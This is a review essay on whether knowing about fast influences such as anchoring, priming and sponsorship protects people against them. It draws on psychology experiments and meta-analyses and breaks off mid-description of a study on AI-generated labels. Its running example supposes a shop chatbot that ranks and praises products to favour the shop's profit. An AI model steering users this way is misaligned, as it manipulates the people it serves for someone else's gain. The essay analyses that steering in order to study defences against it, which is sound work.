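# Limits of user awareness as a defence against fast AI influence

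## Fast influence and the idea of awareness as a defence

Sub-deliberative influence changes what a person believes, chooses or does without going through their deliberate weighing of reasons. Advertisers, shop designers and website designers have long used it, and conversational AI is another channel for it. The usual advice is to learn about it, on the assumption that a person who knows of an influence can resist it. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption for decades, and their results depend heavily on what the person knows and how the influence works.

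A shopper asks a shop's chatbot for help choosing headphones. The chatbot lists four models, puts the one that earns the shop the most at the top, describes it more warmly than the rest and offers to add it to the basket. A notice states that the assistant is an AI and that the shop promotes some products. If awareness works as a defence, the notice lets the shopper choose as they would have without the steering. But the shopper's eye may settle on the top model before they think of the notice. They may remember the notice but not connect it to their growing preference, or they may see the connection and still find the top model more appealing.

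### Fast, unnoticed, uncontrolled

An influence is fast if it acts before the person can deliberate, unnoticed if the person is not aware of it, and uncontrolled if it works even though the person is aware of it. People often use words such as "automatic" or "unconscious" without distinguishing these properties. In *Automaticity*, a review of research on processes that seem to run by themselves, Moors (2016) advised authors always to specify which feature they mean. She defined speed, consciousness and control so that no definition includes another.

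In her definition, a person controls a process when they have a goal for it and that goal brings about the state they want. So control can fail both in someone who never thought of resisting an influence and in someone who is trying hard to resist it. Telling people about an influence may give them the goal of resisting it, but they may still be unable to do so.

A 1977 experiment by the psychologist James Neely shows that knowing about a misleading association can fail to help people who have too little time to use that knowledge. Neely told participants that a word such as "body" would usually be followed by a part of a building, and then timed their responses to the next word. When the next word followed almost at once, "body" still sped up responses to words like "arm", whatever the participants expected. With a longer gap, their responses followed their expectation instead. Wegner and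 Bargh, two social psychologists who discussed the experiment in a 1998 handbook chapter on control and automaticity, concluded that conscious control can override an automatic response, but that doing so takes attention and therefore time.

Other influences go unnoticed even though they leave people plenty of time. W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* describes a study in which shoppers comparing stockings, under no time pressure, favoured the last pair in the row and denied that its position had mattered. The mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more because they have met it repeatedly, can be even slower. Wegner and Bargh attribute it to ease of perception, which grows with each encounter and feels pleasantly familiar. Someone who hears a brand name for months may end up preferring it without ever having judged the product. The effect also appears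 when experimenters flash items too briefly for people to see them, though it is notoriously hard to prove that a person had no awareness of a stimulus at all. The length of the exposure is a poor guide to the speed of the process because, as Moors pointed out, a fleeting stimulus may trigger a slow process and an enduring one may trigger a fast process.

The familiar line illusions are an example of an influence that works in full view. Two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, even though the viewer can now correctly say that they are equal. Knowing the lengths corrects the viewer's judgement without changing how the lines look. Much of the argument about awareness as a defence depends on whether an influence acts through appearance or through judgement.

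### What a person can be aware of

"Awareness" is ambiguous too. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to specify whether consumers are unaware of the feature of the environment that triggers a process, the process itself, or its outcome. A slightly different division works better for deliberate steering, because it involves a second party with a purpose. A person may be aware of the stimulus (the top model has a badge), the intent or tactic behind it (the shop puts badges on the models it earns most from), or its effect on them (without the badge, I would have picked the cheaper pair).

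Awareness of the stimulus is the easiest kind of awareness to have, but it often protects people the least. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people were less likely to help in an apparent emergency when they believed others were present. Wegner and Bargh recount that all the participants said they were aware of the other people but did not think this had made any difference to what they did. In a review of research on consumer choice, Fitzsimons, Hutchinson and colleagues included among the main nonconscious influences both stimuli that people never perceived and stimuli that they consciously perceived but whose effects they did not notice.

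Darley and Latané ended their paper by suggesting that people who understand the forces that make them hesitate may be better able to overcome them, which is very close to the claim examined here. A classic study by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer gives this claim some support. They injected participants with adrenaline and told only some of them what it might do to their bodies. An actor in the room then behaved either euphorically or angrily. The actor's mood affected the participants who did not know why their hearts were racing, but not the informed ones. Knowing the cause of their arousal protected the informed participants from misreading it. Later attempts to repeat the study had mixed results, so it is better as an illustration than as proof. The conditions were also favourable, because the information was specific, came before the influence, and told people how to explain what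 they were about to feel, whereas a notice that "this assistant may promote some products" does much less to prepare users.

People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility to pressure, even when the pressure has been accurately described to them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter instructed participants to give another person electric shocks. Milgram described the experiment to 100 psychiatrists, students and other adults, and all of them said they would stop before 300 volts. Very few of the actual participants did.

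### Dual-process theory and its critics

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from dual-process theories, which hold that two kinds of processing contribute to thought. Popular accounts describe System 1 as fast, unconscious and error-prone, and System 2 as slow, conscious and rational. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a much leaner version. Evans and Stanovich prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "system" wrongly suggests two particular places in the brain. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs when its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people briefly hold and work with information. Type 2 processing draws heavily on working memory and lets people think hypothetically, keeping what they suppose separate from what they believe. Type 1 processing is often fast and unconscious,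 but Evans and Stanovich do not define it by those features, and they list the inference from "fast" to "Type 1" among the fallacies of the popular view.

On their account, Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Whether it does depends partly on how right the default feels. People who are confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If that holds outside the laboratory, steering that makes an option feel right also removes the doubt that would have led someone to check it.

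Some of Evans and Stanovich's evidence comes from logic puzzles in which the believability of a conclusion competes with its validity. Across three experiments, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not. Time pressure makes this bias worse, and so does a second task that occupies working memory. People of higher cognitive ability suppressed the bias, but only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. These puzzles have no opponent, though. Evans and Stanovich call an environment "hostile" to Type 1 processing when, among other things, other people have worked out which cues trigger it and arrange them to their own advantage. Advertisements and supermarket floor plans are examples, and a shop's chatbot could easily be another.

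In social psychology, Bargh distinguished four features of automaticity: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. An influence may be automatic because the person does not know about it, because they did not intend it, because it needs so little attention that it acts before they can reflect, or because it is hard to inhibit. Wegner and Bargh add that it can be hard to inhibit "even when the person was cognizant of the influence". Early models assumed that the features occur together, but Wegner and Bargh count a process as controlled only if it has every feature of conscious control, and as automatic in some sense if it lacks even one. Knowing only that an influence is automatic is therefore almost no help in judging whether a warning would work.

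Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, went further and argued that the division into two types lacks empirical support, contradicts well-established findings and is incoherent. One of their examples, quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. The answer that usually comes to mind first is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Experimenters have found no way to make people think first of 8 cents or 13 cents, so in that sense the answer is uncontrollable. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle. The same mental event therefore has a feature of each supposed type. Pennycook, Evans, Stanovich and two other researchers replied in *The Insidious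 Number Two* (2018) that present-day theorists had already rejected the view under attack. That seems fair for Evans and Stanovich's own 2013 paper, and it concedes the point that matters here, which is that the features of each type don't always occur together.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, doubted that some answers are available only to deliberation. In the experiments he reviewed, participants gave a first answer under time pressure, often while holding something in memory, and then a second answer without a time limit. Those whose final answer was correct had often given it the first time. In one large study across many reasoning tasks, restricting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys also noted that no number of seconds marks the point where intuition stops and deliberation begins. Low, Butterfill and Michael, in *A view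 from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, disagreed with him in part, since they see abundant evidence of responses exclusive to fast or to slow processes in research on how people read others' minds. Sherman and Klein (2023) concluded that researchers have to test which features a process has instead of inferring them from its label, which is probably the safest position.

This weakens the sharp two-part picture, but control can still fail when a person is aware of an influence. They may know its purpose, want to resist it and still respond to it, because the response comes too soon or resisting it takes more attention than they have to spare. People can also sometimes limit the effect of a response they cannot prevent. Patricia Devine's 1989 research on stereotypes, which Wegner and Bargh cite, found that people could not stop a stereotype from coming to mind, but those with the motivation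 could keep it out of their judgement of an individual. Since people can practise a rule until it runs as Type 1 processing, resistance might in principle become fast too. There are several stages between noticing an influence and removing its effect, and each can go wrong.

### Persuasion knowledge and inoculation

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuasion attempts, tactics and motives, which they use to cope with those attempts. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright gave the idea its standard form in 1994. Once the shopper recognises the chatbot's warm description as a sales tactic, it becomes evidence about the shop's interests and weaker evidence about the headphones. The shopper can still choose the promoted pair, since it may be good. But the shopper must have persuasion knowledge and recall it during the attempt. A disclosure is a statement that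 an influence, a sponsor or an AI is present, and it is meant to prompt that recall. A warning is a disclosure that also says the influence may mislead or harm.

Inoculation goes further than warning by exposing people in advance to a weakened form of a manipulative argument or tactic, together with its refutation, so that they can answer the real one. The psychologist William McGuire developed the method in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. For instance, a shopper might see a made-up message claiming that only two items remain, read why sellers use such messages, and learn how to check the claim. The analogy fits arguments and recognisable tactics best. It is less clear what a weakened form of placing an option first in a list would be, or what refuting it would involve.

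### Measuring whether a defence works

Studies of these defences measure perception outcomes and influence outcomes. A perception outcome is what people think of a source, such as how honest or expert they consider a chatbot. An influence outcome is what they then believe, choose or do. The first can change without the second. For example, a shopper may trust a chatbot less after reading a label but buy the same headphones they would have bought without the label. A fall in trust alone therefore does not show that people resisted the chatbot's influence.

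Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary within each group. Suppose unsteered shoppers spend £60 on average, steered shoppers spend £66, and the standard deviation is £20. Then d is 6/20, or 0.3. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If spending follows a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means about 58% of the steered group spend more than the unsteered average, and a d of 0.8 means about 79% do.

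Cohen's d allows comparison across studies with different scales, but the d of a warning gives only the gap between warned and unwarned people. It leaves open how much of the influence remains. For that the useful figure is the share removed:

share removed = 1 − (effect with the defence ÷ effect without it)

Suppose 20% of shoppers choose the promoted headphones without any steering, and 50% choose them with steering but no warning. The effect of the steering is then 30 percentage points. If 41% choose them with steering and a warning, the effect falls to 21 points. The share of the effect removed by the warning is 1 − 21/30, or 30%, so the warning has worked but most of the influence remains. A negative share would mean that the warning had made the influence stronger, and a share above 100% would mean that people had overcorrected and chosen the promoted model less often than they would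 have without steering.

The calculation needs the 20% figure from the group that was never exposed to the influence. A study that compared only warned and unwarned shoppers would find a drop from 50% to 41%, which is not enough to work out how much of the effect the warning removed. If nobody would have chosen the promoted model anyway, the warning removed 18% of the effect. If 35% would have, it removed 60%, and if 41% would have, it removed all of it.

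## From warning to correction: the steps and where they fail

How much of an influence a warning removes depends on what the warned person does next. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what a person needs to do to correct for an influence. They used the term "mental contamination" for unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to judgements, emotions or behaviour the person does not want. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a chapter that updates their account, gives the example of Ms Green, a partner in a law firm. She interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, but wonders whether his race affected her impression.

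*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) lists Wilson and Brekke's conditions for undoing such an influence: people must be aware that a bias has occurred, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them. Ms Green only suspects a bias. Even if she is right and wants to correct it, she cannot find out what she would have thought of the same interview with a white candidate, so she does not know how far to raise her opinion.

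### The arithmetic of correction

A simple model treats a judgement as the person's own view, meaning what they would have thought without the influence, plus a bias. Correction is the attempt to subtract that bias:

judgement = own view + bias

corrected judgement = judgement − estimated bias

error left = bias − estimated bias

The third line follows from the first two. The share of the influence removed is the estimated bias divided by the actual bias. Suppose a shopper would value a pair of headphones at £60, but a chatbot's warm description adds £10, so the shopper now values them at £70. The size of the correction depends on how much of that £70 the shopper attributes to the chatbot.

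| Estimated bias | Corrected judgement | Error left | Share removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £70 | £10 | 0% | No correction |
| £4 | £66 | £6 | 40% | Too little |
| £10 | £60 | £0 | 100% | Exact |
| £15 | £55 | −£5 | 150% | Too much |

If the chatbot made a shopper like the headphones more, but the shopper thinks it put them off, they will adjust their opinion upwards and make the bias worse. If the description had no effect, any correction introduces an error.

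In a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* reproduces, Wilson and Brekke report that greater awareness eliminated the bias in some of the studies they reviewed, led people to adjust too little or too much in others, and led to no adjustment in still others.

### Noticing the influence

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people infer a plausible cause and give that as the reason. In their study of shoppers comparing stockings, described earlier, the four pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

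In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. Even those students may have been guessing, since for some words many more students reported an effect than the pairs could have influenced.

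People also report influences that never happened. Nisbett and Wilson had some students watch a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. Correcting for it would have made their ratings less accurate. Someone looking for influences may well correct for a loud noise but overlook an item's position in a row, because only the noise seems a plausible cause of a low rating.

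These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The experimenters also did not tell people in advance to pay attention to how they were deciding, which is roughly what a warning is meant to do.

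More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies in which people chose between options that differ in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from the choices and compared it with the description. They concluded that people often know how they made such choices, and know it better than informed observers do. But although people can often report their own priorities, a shopper who knows that they put sound quality ahead of price may still be unaware that the chatbot's wording raised their opinion of the sound.

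*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by mistaking the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may answer the sceptics about introspection, but it doesn't help people much against steering. The position of the stockings was a cause, and people have to identify a cause to correct for it. In subliminal priming, people never perceive the stimulus, so they could not identify it without outside help.

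### Wanting to correct it

Someone can accept that an influence works and still think it mainly affects other people. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. Communication researchers describe a similar tendency, the third-person effect, in which people expect a media message to sway others more than themselves. People who believe this have little reason to correct their own judgement.

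Research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, shows a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues gave students an identification number of about 1,930, had them check something about it, and then asked how many physicians the local phone book listed. Of the students who received a number, 79% said it had no effect on their answer. Yet those students guessed 322 on average, against 221 among students who had received no number. The students also rated themselves as slightly less influenced than others (5.22 against 5.43 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect).

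Wanting to be accurate did not solve the problem. In a further study, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whichever of 58 students came closest to the right answer. For some students the prize depended on the question about physicians, and for others on a later question about varieties of rice. The anchor raised estimates of physicians in both groups, and there was no sign that the prize reduced its effect. But students competing on the physicians question thought the anchor had influenced them less than other people, while those competing on the rice question thought it had influenced them more. Only 22 students in this study saw an anchor, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the extra effort seems to have made students more confident without reducing the anchor's effect on them.

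### Direction and size: the anchoring experiments

The students in that study wanted to be right but knew nothing about anchoring. Wilson and colleagues therefore ran a last experiment, with 408 students, in which they warned students about the effect and asked them to avoid it. They told some students only that a number in their heads could affect later answers. They told others, correctly, that large numbers push estimates up, and some of these also heard that their own identification number might do this. Another group was told, wrongly, that large numbers push estimates down. The timing of the warning also varied, from before the students saw the number to after they had given an estimate, which they could then revise.

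None of the warnings eliminated the effect. Students who saw no anchor guessed 219 physicians on average. The group that gave an estimate before its warning started at 745, which puts the bias at about 526. Three groups that received a correct warning before comparing the anchor with the number of physicians averaged 487, 501 and 539. For the middle group, the model gives:

estimated bias = 745 − 501 = 244

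error left = 526 − 244 = 282

share removed = 244 ÷ 526 = 46%

The other two groups come out at 49% and 39%, so on these averages the students corrected in the right direction but only about halfway. The percentages are rough, because Wilson and colleagues found no reliable differences between pairs of anchored groups. Two other results are better evidence that the warnings had an effect. The students who could revise their first estimate lowered it significantly, and those who had received the wrong warning averaged 641, reliably more than the three correctly warned groups combined. The students used the direction they had learned, but nobody could tell them how much to correct.

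Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, thought that warnings might work for a different kind of anchor, one that people generate themselves. For example, many people asked at what temperature vodka freezes start from the freezing point of water, know that this is too high, and adjust downwards. Epley and Gilovich argued that this adjustment takes deliberate effort, so a warning or a payment could get people to adjust further. They argued that an anchor supplied by someone else ("Was the telephone invented before or after 1920?") instead brings to mind information that fits the number. In their two experiments, warnings and incentives affected answers only when the anchors were self-generated, as they had predicted.

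The finding has not held up well. Epley and Gilovich's warning study had 48 participants, recruited at a train station near Boston. Smith and Norris repeated it three times with about 200 people each time (*Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, 2019). Their warning explained anchoring with the example of an estate agent and asked people to adjust their estimates. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one study, made no difference in another and decreased adjustment in the third. With anchors supplied by the experimenters, the warning had no effect.

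Röseler, Bögler and colleagues ran three more replications of this paper and a 2006 follow-up, with 657 participants in total (*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, 2024). Anchoring itself was robust. They found no evidence that warnings changed either kind of anchoring, or that it mattered how much people enjoy thinking or how much else they had on their minds. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a 2021 attempt to repeat part of the follow-up, which its researchers called "an informative failure". The claim that warnings help with self-generated anchors seems best treated as unsupported. In terms of the model, most of these later warnings produced an estimated bias of about zero.

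### When awareness overshoots

Priming occurs when an idea that has recently come to mind influences the next judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness typically rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Awareness of the prime has often led people to overcorrect.

Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh found in 1987 that people who could recall the priming material tended to judge the stranger in the opposite direction to the prime, while people who could not recall it judged in the same direction. Leonard Martin had reported a similar reversal a year earlier among people who believed they had completed the priming task, while those he interrupted partway through judged in the same direction as the prime. But Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, pointed out that neither result shows that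 awareness caused the reversal. Martin varied whether people finished the task, not whether they remembered it. In Lombardi's study, judging against the prime may have taken more thought, which could have improved people's memory of the priming material.

Strack and colleagues therefore manipulated awareness directly. Participants classified tones as high or low and wrote down words they heard alongside them, some of which meant either "friendly" or "dishonourable". Half of them then answered questions about the tone task, which reminded them of the words. Everyone then heard a story about Thomas, a student assistant who passes exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, and rated how likeable he was on a nine-point scale.

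Without the reminder, Thomas scored 6.10 after friendly words and 4.95 after dishonourable ones, a gap of 1.15 in the direction of the primes. With the reminder, he scored 5.60 and 6.95, a gap of 1.35 in the opposite direction. The remaining error is therefore −1.35, and people who got the reminder must have corrected by 1.15 + 1.35 = 2.50 points, or 217% of the bias.

Most of this came from the dishonourable words, after which the reminder raised the rating by 2 points. After friendly words, it lowered the rating by half a point. Strack and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be decent by default, and so assume that negative information has affected their judgement more than positive information has. When participants described Thomas in their own words, the gap closed but barely reversed. Because each group had only about 20 people and the researchers had not predicted the reversal,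 the 217% figure deserves less weight than the direction of the effect.

Awareness can also work well. Jacoby and colleagues (1989) found that people who had read a list of unknown names were later more likely to think those names were famous. They made this mistake less often if they first had to decide whether they had seen each name before. Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995) found that people who had compared their own performance with someone else's could correct their judgements adequately once they realised the other person's performance was irrelevant, as long as they were motivated and had enough attention to spare.

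### Correcting for the bias people expect

Oddly, people who are warned adjust too little for the influence of numbers and too much for that of words. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what people believe about their own minds. Most people find it hard to believe that an arbitrary number could affect an unrelated estimate, but easy to believe that unkind thoughts already in their mind could affect their impression of someone.

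In the flexible correction model of the psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener, people who look for a bias and find a possible source of it then correct their judgement in the direction, and by the amount, that their own theory of the bias suggests. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1993), Petty and Wegener objected that earlier studies seemed to assume that a context naturally pulls judgements towards itself, so that correcting always means moving away from it. In their model, someone who thinks the context has pushed their judgement away will move it back towards the context.

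Petty and Wegener's steps are much like Wilson and Brekke's. The main difference is that Wilson and Brekke ask what people would need to know to correct successfully, whereas Petty and Wegener ask what people do with the beliefs they have. People can therefore correct for a bias that isn't there. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in a later paper also titled *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this with students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech for compulsory final exams by a speaker who had either praised or insulted them in an interview. Just before giving their opinions, half read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their ratings.

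In the first experiment, with 120 students, the likeable speaker won more support than the dislikeable one without the instruction (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). With the instruction, this advantage slightly reversed (−0.07 against 0.23). The instruction did not make students more sensitive to whether the speaker's arguments were strong or weak. So correcting for a bias seems to be separate from thinking hard about the message, and advice to "think carefully" may not prompt it.

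The second experiment compared attentive readers with distracted ones, who had to memorise a seven-digit number and read that the exams were ten years off. Without the instruction, the speaker's likeability had a large effect on the distracted readers (12.14 against 6.00) and almost none on the attentive ones (9.00 against 8.43). The instruction produced similar corrections in both groups. Since the attentive readers had almost no bias to remove, the warning created one, and they favoured the proposal more when the speaker had insulted them. The experiment had only 56 students across eight conditions, so it needs repeating.

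The same experiment produced accidental evidence about motive. The speaker had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan, and midway through the study Michigan's football team ended Ohio State's unbeaten season. Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately and found that the instruction had no effect on students' opinions. Students in those sessions also reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, whether or not they had read the instruction. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for a strong feeling they regard as justified.

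### What a label can supply

A label helps most with noticing the influence. On a shop's chatbot, it can draw attention to a recommendation and the motive behind it, for instance by explaining that the shop earns most from the product at the top of the list. The shopper can then infer the direction of the bias: the chatbot makes that product look better than it otherwise would. A sponsorship label can do the same when people see and understand it. A bare "AI-generated" label doesn't indicate the direction, so people have to rely on their own theory of how the content might sway them.

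Warnings less reliably give people a motive to correct their judgments. In the 1996 experiment, the kind of warning students received changed how strongly they thought anchors influenced other people, but not how strongly they thought the anchor had influenced them. A shopper could likewise believe a label and still think it is meant for more gullible customers.

Shoppers probably can't learn from a label how much a chatbot has biased them personally. A shop could measure and publish its chatbot's average effect on shoppers' valuations, say £5 per pair of headphones. But the chatbot could add £10 to one shopper's valuation and nothing to another's. If both then subtract £5, the first valuation is still £5 too high and the second is now £5 too low, so neither shopper has recovered their own view even though the errors average out to zero.

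Courts face much the same difficulty when they tell jurors to disregard evidence. Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000) applied the flexible correction model to jury instructions in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*. In a 1980 mock trial that Strack and colleagues describe, jurors who learned that a piece of evidence was invalid corrected their verdicts more when it had pointed to guilt than when it had pointed to innocence.

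The last step, making the adjustment, can also fail. An irrelevant attribute, such as reading speed, can give a candidate an unfair advantage in a selection test. A statistical model can remove this advantage. *Achieving More With Less* (2020) reports three experiments in which people chose between two candidates, one of whom had such an advantage. Participants substantially preferred that candidate, and so chose the less suitable person.

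People can avoid having to estimate the size of a bias if they recompute a judgement instead of adjusting it, a distinction made by Strack and colleagues. Recomputing means setting the suspect information aside and forming the judgement again from other information that the influence has not already affected. The need for such information may explain why knowledge protected people in the first of Wilson and colleagues' anchoring studies. An anchor of 1,930 raised estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations among students who knew little about the subject, but not among those who knew more, presumably because they could recall an answer of their own.

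Recomputing also suits the shopper better, because a choice between four pairs of headphones can't be corrected by subtracting £10. Shoppers can go back to a budget they set and an independent test they read before opening the chat. But if everything they know about headphones came from the chatbot, they have nothing else to go on, however clear the label is.

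## Disclosure labels and persuasion knowledge

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Rules in Europe and the United States also require disclosure of paid content in blogs, films and games. These rules assume that people who recognise an attempt to influence them can deal with it. How well disclosure works depends on what people learn from the label and what they are trying to judge.

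### How a label should work

In Friestad and Wright's model, a label helps by bringing people's persuasion knowledge to mind. Suppose a blogger praises a pair of headphones and adds a note that the maker supplied them for free. The reader has to see the note and recognise the post as advertising. The praise, which had looked like a listener's honest enthusiasm, then looks like part of a sales effort. Friestad and Wright call this a change in meaning. Finally, the reader copes by analysing the post, judging it more critically or just interpreting it differently.

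Coping can include accepting the message, as when the reader decides that the blogger is sincere and buys the headphones. But as Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, researchers usually expect people to resist sponsored content, because they may feel deceived when they discover that it is advertising. People may also push back because they feel that someone is trying to restrict their freedom of choice, a response psychologists call reactance.

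Eisend and colleagues distinguish recognising that something is advertising from understanding that its purpose is to sell a product or change people's opinions of it. A reader can see "#spon" and recognise the post as an advert without thinking about what the sponsor wants from them.

### Sponsorship disclosures

Eisend and colleagues pooled 61 papers that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who saw none. They reported the results as correlations, which the table below also converts to approximate values of Cohen's d, assuming equal-sized groups.

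| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.132 | −0.27 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Recalling the brand | 0.104 | 0.21 | No |
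| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 | −0.05 | No |

Disclosures had a medium-sized effect on what people knew about the content, a small effect on what they thought of the brand, and almost no effect on what they intended to do. The last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on labels to protect shoppers, and it comes from by far the largest combined sample, of more than 137,000 people. These figures can't be used to calculate what share of the content's influence the disclosures removed, because the comparison included no group that never saw the content.

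To find out how disclosures work, Eisend and colleagues fitted a path model, which estimates how much each variable changes with another when the rest of the model is held constant. Disclosure increased understanding directly (0.182) and also by way of recognition:

0.255 × 0.294 = 0.075

Together these make up the total of 0.257. People who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better (0.363) but did not like it significantly less (−0.023). People who understood the persuasive intent liked the brand less (−0.326), with no significant change in how well they remembered it. A label that only helps people recognise advertising may therefore benefit the advertiser.

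The path model is weaker evidence than the table. The experimenters controlled who saw a disclosure, but they measured recognition and understanding without controlling them. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to suspect its motives, which would produce the same correlation. Some of the links are also based on only three or four results. Still, the wording of the label seems to matter in the way the model implies. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent had a stronger effect on understanding than those that did not (0.449 against 0.203), and disclosures with the word "advertising" had a stronger effect on recognition (0.418 against 0.204).

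Disclosures lowered attitudes to the brand considerably when they came after the content (−0.348), but hardly at all at other times (−0.048). Perhaps people feel more deceived when they find out late, or perhaps the disclosure was fresher in their minds when the researchers asked for their opinion. In either case, a late label can't help someone who has already bought the product.

The model also requires people to have some persuasion knowledge already. Disclosure increased recognition among adults (0.300) but barely did so among children and adolescents (0.019), who have had less time to learn how advertising works and need the labels most. Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) extended the approach to consumer settings more generally in their meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*.

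### Warnings before a message

Since the 1960s, social psychologists had been testing a stronger kind of notice, in which they warned people that someone was about to argue against their views and measured the effect on their attitudes. In 2003, Wood and Quinn pooled these experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* and found that warnings shifted attitudes one way before the message arrived and the other way afterwards.

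Surprisingly, people who were warned about a persuasive message moved towards its position before anyone had given them an argument for it (d = 0.37, from 20 comparisons). Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation that a warning makes people worry about being gullible. Someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. This explanation fits the finding that people shifted more when they expected to hear from an expert (0.71) than from a peer (−0.04).

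Advance agreement occurred mostly on topics that didn't affect people much. Three experiments varied how much the topic mattered, for instance by telling students that a tuition increase or a new exam would take effect either immediately or in several years. The warning pushed people away from the coming message when the topic mattered more to them (−0.31) and moved them very slightly towards it when the topic mattered less (0.07), though the second shift could be chance. Across the other studies of topics that mattered less, the shift towards the message was larger and more reliable (0.41).

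Once people had heard the message, the warning usually made them more resistant. Warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did (d = −0.38, from 17 comparisons). Seven comparisons set warned people against others who had received neither warning nor message, and the warned people still agreed with the message slightly more (0.21). Putting the two figures together gives a rough share removed:

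0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.21) = 64%

This figure combines results from different studies, and the 0.21 is uncertain. Fukada's 1986 experiment, which made both comparisons with 31 people in each group, gives a lower figure of 39%. A warning apparently removes a substantial part of a message's effect, but usually not all of it.

Warned people seem to resist by preparing counterarguments, which takes attention. In two experiments from 1992 that Wood and Quinn include, warnings produced very strong resistance (−1.50 and −1.57). When people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the resistance disappeared (0.56 and 0.12, neither reliably different from zero). The groups had only 20 to 40 people each, but a third experiment showed the same pattern. Someone who glances at a label while scrolling is probably more like the distracted participants.

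Forewarning studies also tested people who already disagreed with the message and so had the advantage of a position to defend. A shopper who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy usually has no view yet.

### Labels on AI-made text and images

Unlike a sponsorship label, a label stating that an AI wrote a message gives readers no motive to be suspicious of, and it may not make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the argument and rated the policy again. Some saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and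 some saw no label.

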